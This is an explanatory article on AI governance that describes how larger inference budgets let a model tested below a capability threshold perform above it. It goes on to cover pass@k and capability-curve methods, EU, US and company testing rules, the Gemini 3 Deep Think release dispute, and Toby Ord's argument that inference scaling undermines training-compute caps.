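# Capability Thresholds and Inference Budgets: When a Model Tested as Safe Becomes More Capable in Use

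## Capability thresholds and inference budgets

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a law, an international agreement or a company's own policy requires safeguards or forbids release. An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on one task, measured in tokens, attempts, money or time. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes; a short English word is usually one token.) Models tend to succeed at more hard tasks when they have larger budgets, so a model that testers place below a threshold using a small budget may cross it when a user gives it a larger one, even though nobody has altered the model.

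This matters most for agreements that try to hold back dangerous AI by limiting training compute, because those limits don't restrict how much compute users can use to run a model once it has been trained.

### How developers train, test and release a model

The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants go through two stages of training. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to high scores.

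Before release, developers and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A tester might ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw, and count how often it succeeds. Good testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by giving it tools, better instructions and software that helps it keep track of a long task. If the results reach a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. Otherwise the developer releases it, as a paid service on its own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

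Testers cap the steps, tokens, time or money that a model may use on each attempt, which keeps tests affordable and results comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) points out that these caps also rest on the assumption that extra budget would not change the result much.

### What a pretraining-only cap leaves out

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A training-compute threshold is a limit or trigger based on the total FLOP used to train a model. A pretraining-only cap is narrower because it counts only the FLOP used in pretraining, the first stage of training.

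Suppose an agreement forbids pretraining runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer complies by stopping at 9 × 10²³. The developer may then do unlimited reinforcement learning, and its customers may run the finished model for as long as they like, without any of that compute counting toward the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further gaps, including distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's outputs to train one that needs less compute, and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining.

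Some proposals close part of the gap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires declaration, approval and oversight above 10²². It also covers post-training, prohibiting runs above 10²³. But none of these thresholds applies to inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the training-compute regimes in current law, including the European Union's, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference either.

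### Serial and parallel scaling

A user can use an inference budget on one long attempt or on many separate ones. In the first approach, called serial scaling, the model keeps working within a single run. It plans, writes code, reads error messages and abandons approaches that fail. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in very long runs the surrounding software replaces older material with a summary and lets the model continue.

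In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same task several times, starting afresh each time. Language models pick their tokens partly at random, so two attempts will usually differ, and one may succeed where the other failed. Finding the successful attempt requires a verifier, which is any way of telling a correct attempt from a wrong one. For a computer program, the verifier can be a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code gives the right outputs. For a cyberattack, it can be a check of whether the attacker has got in.

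Researchers were measuring parallel scaling years before serial scaling attracted much notice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, reported results for both one and 100 attempts per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the same technique to real software bugs. The model it tested fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed with one attempt.

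Serial scaling became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing at the time of use. On a hard American mathematics exam for school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Repeated attempts added to the gains from longer reasoning. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

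Models were slower to benefit from larger inference budgets on longer tasks. According to AISI, until about November 2025 many models in cybersecurity tests soon stopped improving as their budgets grew, because they lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. Developers now sometimes publish results across a range of budgets. After one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing.

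### The capability curve

If success depends on the budget, one score cannot describe a model, and testers need to plot the success rate against the budget. This plot is the capability curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, construct it by running a model on a set of tasks, several times each, with a generous token limit. For every run they record how many tokens the model had used when it first produced a correct answer. For tasks that a run either solves or fails, the curve is then

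S(t) = (runs solved within t tokens) ÷ (all runs).

If three out of ten runs succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens, then S(2 million) is 10%, S(5 million) is 20% and S(50 million) is 30%. One set of long runs therefore also gives the success rate at every smaller budget. However, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, points out that a model that expects a small budget may approach a task differently from one that expects a large budget. Separate short runs would then not match the early part of a long one.

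S(t) can never fall as t grows, because a run that has succeeded stays in the count. If testers stop at T tokens, they record every run still going as a failure, although some of those runs would have succeeded with more tokens. S(T) is therefore a fair estimate of what the model can do with T tokens, but only a lower bound on what it can do with a larger budget.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve near T. Most curves eventually reach a plateau, where more budget adds almost nothing. If the testers stopped well into the plateau, a larger budget would fix few of the remaining failures, and METR considers a score at one fixed budget sufficient in such cases. If the curve was still climbing, they know only that the model can do at least this well. McFadyen and colleagues check whether a curve is still climbing by comparing the score at the token limit with the score at half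 the limit and converting the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything under one point as weak growth.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling either, because time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor handling of long runs can flatten a curve that better elicitation would raise. Measured success also depends on the scoring method. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any answer submitted during it was right, which is generous to a model that can't identify the right answer among those it submitted. When they counted only the first or the last answer, in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

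### A worked example of serial scaling

AISI's March 2026 article gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The article also reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Combining the two gives a curve that can be used to estimate success rates at other budgets.

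Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points along the way, which makes about 5.4 points per doubling:

S(t) ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(t ÷ 2 million).

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% |
| 4 million | 10.4% |
| 8 million | 15.8% |
| 16 million | 21.2% |
| 32 million | 26.5% |
| 50 million | 30.0% |

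If the capability threshold were 20%, the model would need another 15 points, or about 2.8 doublings of the token budget, and would cross the threshold near 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 2 million would report a score of 5%, a quarter of the threshold. Testers who stopped at 10 million would find 17.5% and could truthfully say that the model had stayed below the threshold, but it would be over the threshold for a user with 40% more tokens. Those testers would have had warning if they had used McFadyen and colleagues' check, since the score climbs by about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

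This curve is a straight line on a graph whose horizontal axis gives each doubling of the token budget the same width. The line would pass 100% at roughly 410 billion tokens and fall below zero just above 1 million, so a real curve has to bend at both ends. It may well flatten far short of 100%, because some tasks may be beyond the model at any budget. The straight middle section probably comes from the mix of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later article, suggests that each larger budget lets a model complete some longer tasks, and the success rate stops rising once no such tasks remain. The formula is therefore reasonable for estimating success rates between 2 and 50 million tokens, but a regulator can't use it to find where the plateau begins.

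### A worked example of parallel scaling

For separate attempts the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p is 0.5%, so that the model fails 199 times out of 200. The probability of at least one success is 4.9% in ten attempts, 39% in a hundred, and 99.3% in a thousand. It crosses the 20% threshold used earlier at the 45th attempt. A team that gives the model ten attempts at this task will therefore see only failures 95% of the time, even though a user who makes a thousand attempts is almost certain to succeed.

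As k grows, pass@k follows an S-shaped path, which *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots for p = 4%: hardly any movement at first, then a steep climb, then a plateau near 100%. In practice nobody knows p and testers have to estimate it. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. The usual method, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include at least one of them:

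pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. One success in 200 attempts gives a pass@10 of exactly 5%. The method only works when n is at least as large as k, so those 200 attempts cannot supply an estimate of pass@1,000.

The 99.3% figure assumes, among other things, that the attempts are independent and that each has the same small chance of success. If a model has a fixed blind spot on a task, the thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Applying the formula to an average success rate across many tasks causes a related error. If a model always solves one of 200 tasks and never solves the other 199, its average score is 0.5%, and it remains 0.5% after a thousand attempts at each task. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) avoids this error by applying the formula to each problem separately before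 averaging.

The other condition is a verifier that can pick out a successful attempt. In the Codex paper, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem and unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the unit tests were replaced by a rule that chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain was lost, even though the correct programs were still among the 100 attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer will usually have a good verifier, but someone following a model's advice on a slow laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks which version was right.

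Parallel scaling also cannot always replace serial scaling with the same total number of tokens. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Under the two conditions above, 25 short attempts use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt, and at least one of them succeeds 72% of the time. But if the task needs at least 30 million tokens of continuous work, as one of AISI's simulated network attacks did for every model AISI tested, then p is zero for the short attempts and they will all fail, however many are run.

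### At what budget should an agreement judge a model?

In the serial example, three teams testing the same model at different inference budgets could correctly report 5%, 17.5% and 30%. A threshold of 20% therefore has no definite meaning without a specified budget, and the parties to an agreement need to decide which budget to use when judging a model.

There are four main views on what inference spending means for thresholds. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that heavy inference spending threatens the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, because it could make a model trained below a cap perform as well as models trained well above it. Ruiloba Portilla, responding to Ord in an analysis for a MIRI fellowship, argues that every model's gains eventually flatten as inference spending rises, and that more training compute gives better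 results at any inference budget. A training cap would therefore still limit what users can reach, provided that its drafters allow for some gain from inference. The AI researcher Noam Brown, in his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, wants testers to report the whole curve of performance against inference budget, and companies' safety policies to account for realistic high-budget use. In an agreement, this would mean stating each capability threshold for a named inference budget, called the reference budget. *Beyond Training* keeps training thresholds as a first screen and looks to controls on inference compute, so that governments could limit the budget itself instead of guessing how large it will be.

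## What current laws and company policies say about testing budgets

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and let developers choose how much inference compute to use in testing. The European Union has gone furthest in addressing inference. Its code of practice for AI developers lists an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to reassess a model, but gives no figure for how much testers should use. Companies' own policies are no more specific. In February 2026, Google released a high-compute mode called Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing a safety assessment of it, and the argument that followed was largely about whether extra inference warrants new tests.

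### Training-compute triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* also lists a British code of practice, which has no statutory force and uses similar benchmarks.

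American states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess capability thresholds. They choose the test methods, including the inference budget, and decide how much a model has to change before they must publish a new report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same training-compute figure and also sets no inference budget. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, group both states' laws with the EU's as rules that focus on developers' decisions about building and releasing models.

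A training-compute trigger doesn't need an inference budget because it only selects models for a closer look, but it may select too many. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code expected the duties to fall on about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces alongside the code. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and suggest that the European Commission explore other thresholds, including ones related to capability. A capability threshold would require the Commission to choose an inference budget, which the current trigger does not.

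### The EU code of practice

Developers can choose whether to follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models are mandatory. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026, including by recalling models.

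Developers who sign the code agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Examples of how to do this include adjusting inference compute, providing tools, fine-tuning and improving instructions. A developer could derive a token budget from that standard by estimating what a plausible attacker can afford, but the code leaves the calculation to the developer.

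Under one of the code's opening principles, developers should also consider the computing resources available at inference time, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A developer that expects its customers to use much larger budgets in a year therefore has some reason to test at those budgets now.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, such as poor elicitation, and for improvements in capability after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. It is hard to choose a size without a capability curve. Suppose a developer halves the 20% threshold from the earlier serial-scaling example and withholds any model that scores above 10%. The model in that example passes because it scores 5% with 2 million tokens, but it still reaches 20% when a user gives it 14 million.

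Inference compute can also trigger new tests under the code. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they may define by inference compute, training compute, time or several other measures. They must also do a full reassessment and send the EU's AI Office an updated report if something has materially undermined their reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. The code gives the example of a material change in capability through an "increase in inference compute".

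How quickly the developer must act depends on what caused the increase. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment before putting the changed version on the market, and a new high-compute mode could plausibly fall under this rule. If the developer has changed nothing and customers start using more tokens because the price has fallen, it has a "reasonable" period to respond after becoming aware of the problem. Developers must also update the report for their most capable models every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities have not changed.

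A developer could use this reporting system to set a reference budget. Its report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. The developer could write, for example, that the case holds up to 50 million tokens per task. Evidence that users had gone well past that figure would be grounds for updating the report, because the code says there are such grounds when any of these conditions occurs. The public might never learn the figure, because the AI Office receives the full report but the developer publishes only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

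### Company policies

The large developers' own policies rest on capability thresholds, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company tries to test each model with "appropriate" inference compute and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) to estimate what other people are likely to build with it. It acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do, so tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff.

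Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level as a safety margin. According to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. The margin is meant to cover progress between tests, but any gain that users get from larger inference budgets would also use up part of it, and the framework doesn't divide the margin between the two.

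Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model. It repeats the assessment if a later version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier conclusion. It checks for changes in capability at the end of post-training runs. Giving an unchanged model more inference compute would not automatically prompt this check, because it involves no post-training run, but the company also monitors its models after release.

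One of the framework's critical levels does include a kind of budget. A model reaches this level when it can do the work of any Google research team working to improve AI, at roughly the team's total cost. A model that needed ten times the team's budget would stay below the level, but it could reach it with no change in its abilities if the price of inference fell far enough.

Anthropic has used more exact triggers for retesting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, the company required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) or six months of fine-tuning. The tests included attempts to elicit capabilities in attacker scenarios and forecasts of future capability. Neither trigger depended on how much inference customers used.

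Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, testers should approximate everything that the attacker they have in mind could extract from the model, using its highest-capability settings and the best scaffolding available. This covers high-compute settings that OpenAI itself offers, but the framework sets no token limit for an attacker who keeps going. OpenAI must reassess the model if deployment conditions change so much that earlier findings no longer apply, or if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

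Testing for the most a model could ever do may be impractical. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that this ceiling is becoming harder to find because looking for it takes inference and scaffolding experiments. They describe developers as moving towards the narrower question of what someone with given resources can get out of the model in a given time. Answering that question requires an estimate of the attacker's budget, which makes up most of a reference budget. They add that developers may still fail to anticipate everything people will do with a model.

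### Budgets in published tests

Some developers already adjust the inference budget in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's review of company practice found flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results (success in at least one of five attempts) in some tests of CBRN knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives unusually full figures for Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini models follow several lines of reasoning in parallel before they answer. In Deep Think's cyber tests, the model had to break into simulated computers and find hidden information, and testers counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

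| Cyber test | Attempts per challenge | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks, easy | 10 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomous attacks, medium | 20 | 13 of 13 |
| Autonomous attacks, hard | 10 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 32 to 46 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 32 to 46 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 50 | 4 of 12 |

For AI research, the testers used five engineering tasks that take people several hours each. The model made at least 20 attempts at each, and the testers combined the results to estimate what it would achieve in a total of 32 hours. It scored 0.96 on average, on a scale where 1 matches a carefully prepared human solution.

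Ten to fifty attempts are enough to find abilities that a model shows fairly often, but they can easily miss rarer ones. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts will all fail 90% of the time, and fifty will all fail 61% of the time. With a larger budget, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might therefore have solved some of the ten hard attack challenges that it failed. Google DeepMind considered its hardest challenges the closest to real attacks.

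The number of attempts also doesn't fully measure the budget. One attempt in Deep Think mode includes several parallel lines of reasoning, so fifty Deep Think attempts may use far more computation than fifty attempts by the ordinary model. The cyber results don't include token counts, so nobody can use them to draw a capability curve.

### Earlier high-compute modes

Google fully assessed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think when it released the mode in August 2025, because the mode's results differed so much from those of the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8% against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also given Deep Think additional reinforcement learning, so the gain did not come from inference alone.

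Fifteen experts, eight of them from the company, examined how much the model could help a poorly resourced attacker build a CBRN weapon. They estimated that, compared with searching the web, it gave substantial help with some steps. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, and could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. The company therefore released the mode with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and the power to disable abusive accounts. In cybersecurity the model met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but not the critical level.

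OpenAI had taken a different approach two months earlier with o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer. It published no separate safety assessment and referred users to the one for o3, saying that the underlying model was the same. That is a sound reason only if the tests of o3 had already covered budgets as large as o3-pro's.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think episode

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it gave safety testers access to the new Deep Think mode before releasing it to subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google reports that the version subscribers then received scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

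Google upgraded its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the mode's score rose to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 41.0% to 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model available to the public at the time, scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no model card or safety results for the upgrade.

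Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said it would be "nuts" to skip an assessment after such a jump in capability. He also worried about incentives, because companies that disclose risks are criticized for what they disclose, while a company that publishes nothing may escape criticism. Google had faced a similar complaint the year before, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Fortune, 2025). Critics accused it of breaking commitments it had made to the American government and at an international summit.

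According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected an initial statement and then answered that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google added that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would soon share the results. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the delay and the claim that the tests were optional unacceptable.

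Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics were focused on the wrong problem. If Deep Think was just Gemini 3 Pro with good scaffolding and a lot of inference, outsiders could probably build something like it from the released model, and with more money they could build something much more capable. Any danger would then have begun when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and a separate card for Deep Think would have come too late to help. Brown blamed safety policies that companies had mostly designed in about 2023, before extra inference made so much difference. He wanted companies to test models at high budgets from the start.

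Mowshowitz replied that testing was necessary whether or not Brown was right about the scaffolding. If outsiders could already build an equally good system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one before releasing it, and other companies should do the same with their models. If Google's system was noticeably better than anything outsiders could build, it needed its own tests. He also argued that much of the difficulty of using $1,000 of inference is working out how to use it well, so a product that does this for anyone who pays makes the capability available to more people, including malicious ones.

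This exchange was based on the assumption that the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but it turned out to run on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released the following week. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, likewise describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of the new release. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary mode. The new model therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, and the high-compute mode accounts for only 7.5.

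Those figures come from a single benchmark, and a score already near 80% leaves a high-compute mode less room to improve. They still weaken Brown's reply as a defence of this release. On 12 February outsiders could not have rebuilt the upgraded mode from the public model, because the model it ran on was not yet public. His general argument still applies to modes that run on a model the public already has, as this one did a week later.

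The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro included the missing assessment. Google DeepMind had run the full set of tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached none of the critical levels. On CBRN weapons, the model gave accurate and usable information but not enough detail on the critical stages. Its average score on the AI research tasks was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold.

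The cyber results were the most informative about inference, because testers compared the model with and without Deep Think. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once they accounted for the cost of inference, and it showed no sign of greater capability even at high levels of inference. An attacker with a fixed sum of money would apparently have done better with the ordinary mode, so testing only the most expensive setting could have underestimated what an attacker could do with that sum. The card doesn't state how many tokens or attempts "high" meant, or whether either mode's performance had plateaued.

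The EU code might not have settled the argument, even though Google had signed it and the upgrade was a deliberate change. The code requires a reassessment only if a change materially undermines the earlier case for releasing the model, and the developer makes that judgement first. Any report would have gone to the AI Office, so the lack of a public card does not show that Google broke the code. The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules until six months later.

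## The case that inference scaling defeats training caps

Laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models assume that training largely determines what a model can do. In February 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in an essay for Forethought that this assumption was failing. He wrote that rapid growth in inference at the time of use would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds".

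### Ord's exchange rate

Ord began with reports from late 2024 that leading developers had gained little from pretraining models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because they were running out of good text. Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could improve by reasoning for longer. Ord considered a future in which pretraining grew slowly or not at all, and developers put most of their extra compute into inference.

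To compare the two kinds of compute he needed an exchange rate. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference on a task often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so one order of inference is worth between 0.5 and 1 order of pretraining. Ord proposed a rule of thumb within that range:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

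A model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. If a user gives it 10,000 times more inference (four orders of magnitude), the rule adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude to its equivalent training compute. With no further training, the model should then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is well above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American laws.

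The answer depends heavily on the exchange rate, as this table shows for the same model:

| Extra inference | Equivalent training FLOP at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 100,000 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

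The gain from a larger inference budget also depends on how much inference the model normally uses. A reasoning model already writes long chains of thought in ordinary use, so it probably already has some of that gain. Giving it 10,000 times its normal budget may improve it less than the same increase would improve a model that normally answers straight away.

### Why a few tasks are enough

A larger model uses more compute on every answer, including the easy ones. Inference scaling is more flexible, because a user can apply 1,000 times the normal compute to a hard mathematics problem and nothing extra to the rest. Ord thought the first threat to thresholds would come from someone using a very large multiplier, such as 100,000, on a few important tasks. By his rule, that is equivalent to increasing training compute by 3.5 orders of magnitude.

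The rough figures in his appendix show why this is feasible. He assumes that a GPT-4-level model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens and writes about 1,000 tokens per answer. With 100,000 times more inference, an answer takes 100 million tokens. A thousand such answers take 100 billion tokens, or 1% of the pretraining total. Ten billion such answers would take 100,000 times the pretraining total, so no company could offer this to everyone.

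Ord expects inference scaling to help most on tasks whose answers people can check objectively, and on tasks that take a person a long time. Many cyberattacks fit that description. Biological weapons fit it less well, though he later mentions them as another case where an attacker needs help with only a few tasks.

The same reasoning applies to models with published weights. Ord expected large inference bills to make these models less useful to most people and less dangerous overall. Goemans and colleagues worry that as extra inference narrows the gap with the best proprietary models, malicious users will turn to models with published weights to avoid a company's safeguards. The cost of inference would deter someone who wanted to run a model on a large scale much more than someone with a handful of tasks.

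### Ord's evidence and the plateaus he conceded

Ord's main example was o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. On the first ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without its performance leveling off.

This shows that a developer can find productive uses for 10,000 times more inference, but not that an unchanged model gains 2.8 orders of magnitude from it, because o3 and o1-mini are different models. Ord had urged caution about these results a month earlier in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which points out that OpenAI had tuned o3 for the benchmark and that nobody had published results for o1 and o3 at the same inference cost. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88%, against 32% for the best version of o1, but it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. Ord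 (2025) noted that April that the benchmark's organisers had since raised their cost estimate for the cheaper version of o3 tenfold.

Ord also conceded that many methods of using inference plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference might waste most of it. He thought developers were quickly finding ways to delay these plateaus, so his argument depends partly on a forecast about research. Ruiloba Portilla replies that plateaus have persisted, which makes the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP doubtful.

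A developer can also use inference to improve a model's weights. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The system searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, and the developers trained its network to predict the results of the search, then repeated the process with the improved network. The final network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. If this worked for language models, a developer could use a lot of inference to produce training material and then sell a model that no longer needed that inference. The EU's threshold counts inference used during training, but a cap on pretraining alone could leave much of it out. Ord later added that developers' apparent lack of success with this method for language models was a reason to doubt its usefulness.

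### The October 2025 version

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published that October, makes a weaker claim. It says that inference would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on training compute. In the section he had headed "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds", Ord now says that inference will "complicate" the strategy.

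Ord kept the example of the 10²⁴ FLOP model but replaced the formula behind it with the range of 3 to 10 times. He also added that gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference. That caveat makes the example harder to defend, because the example requires gains to continue for four orders of magnitude.

He also says governments don't have to abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with large training runs. This is a good defence of a threshold like the EU's, which only has to select the leading models for closer examination. It is a weaker defence of an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to prevent anyone from having a sufficiently dangerous model. That agreement would fail if a model below the cap became dangerous enough with more inference, even if prohibited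 models would have been more dangerous.

In the revised version, Ord recommends that regulators consider inference when they assess a model's risk. He suggests relying more on capability thresholds, with tests that assume large inference budgets. He thinks that the EU could do this under its existing law but that California could not under SB 53.

### Smaller models that match larger ones

Later work further supports the argument, though several of the examples mix the effects of inference and better training. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi uses the term "threshold decoupling" for what Ord described. Piochi defines it as combining a training run below the threshold with enough inference to reach the level of the leading models, so that the developer avoids the stricter rules. Piochi also proposes reforms to testing and disclosure.

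Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. A model below the threshold can therefore perform as well as a leading one. But o1 also reasons at length before answering, so the match doesn't show that R1 used inference to make up for less training. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

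Goemans and colleagues give an example that isolates the effect of inference much better, from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A model first writes several solutions to the same problem. The software then repeatedly shows the model small random groups of these solutions and asks it to write a better one. The model can reuse any correct steps in a wrong solution, and the method needs no outside verifier.

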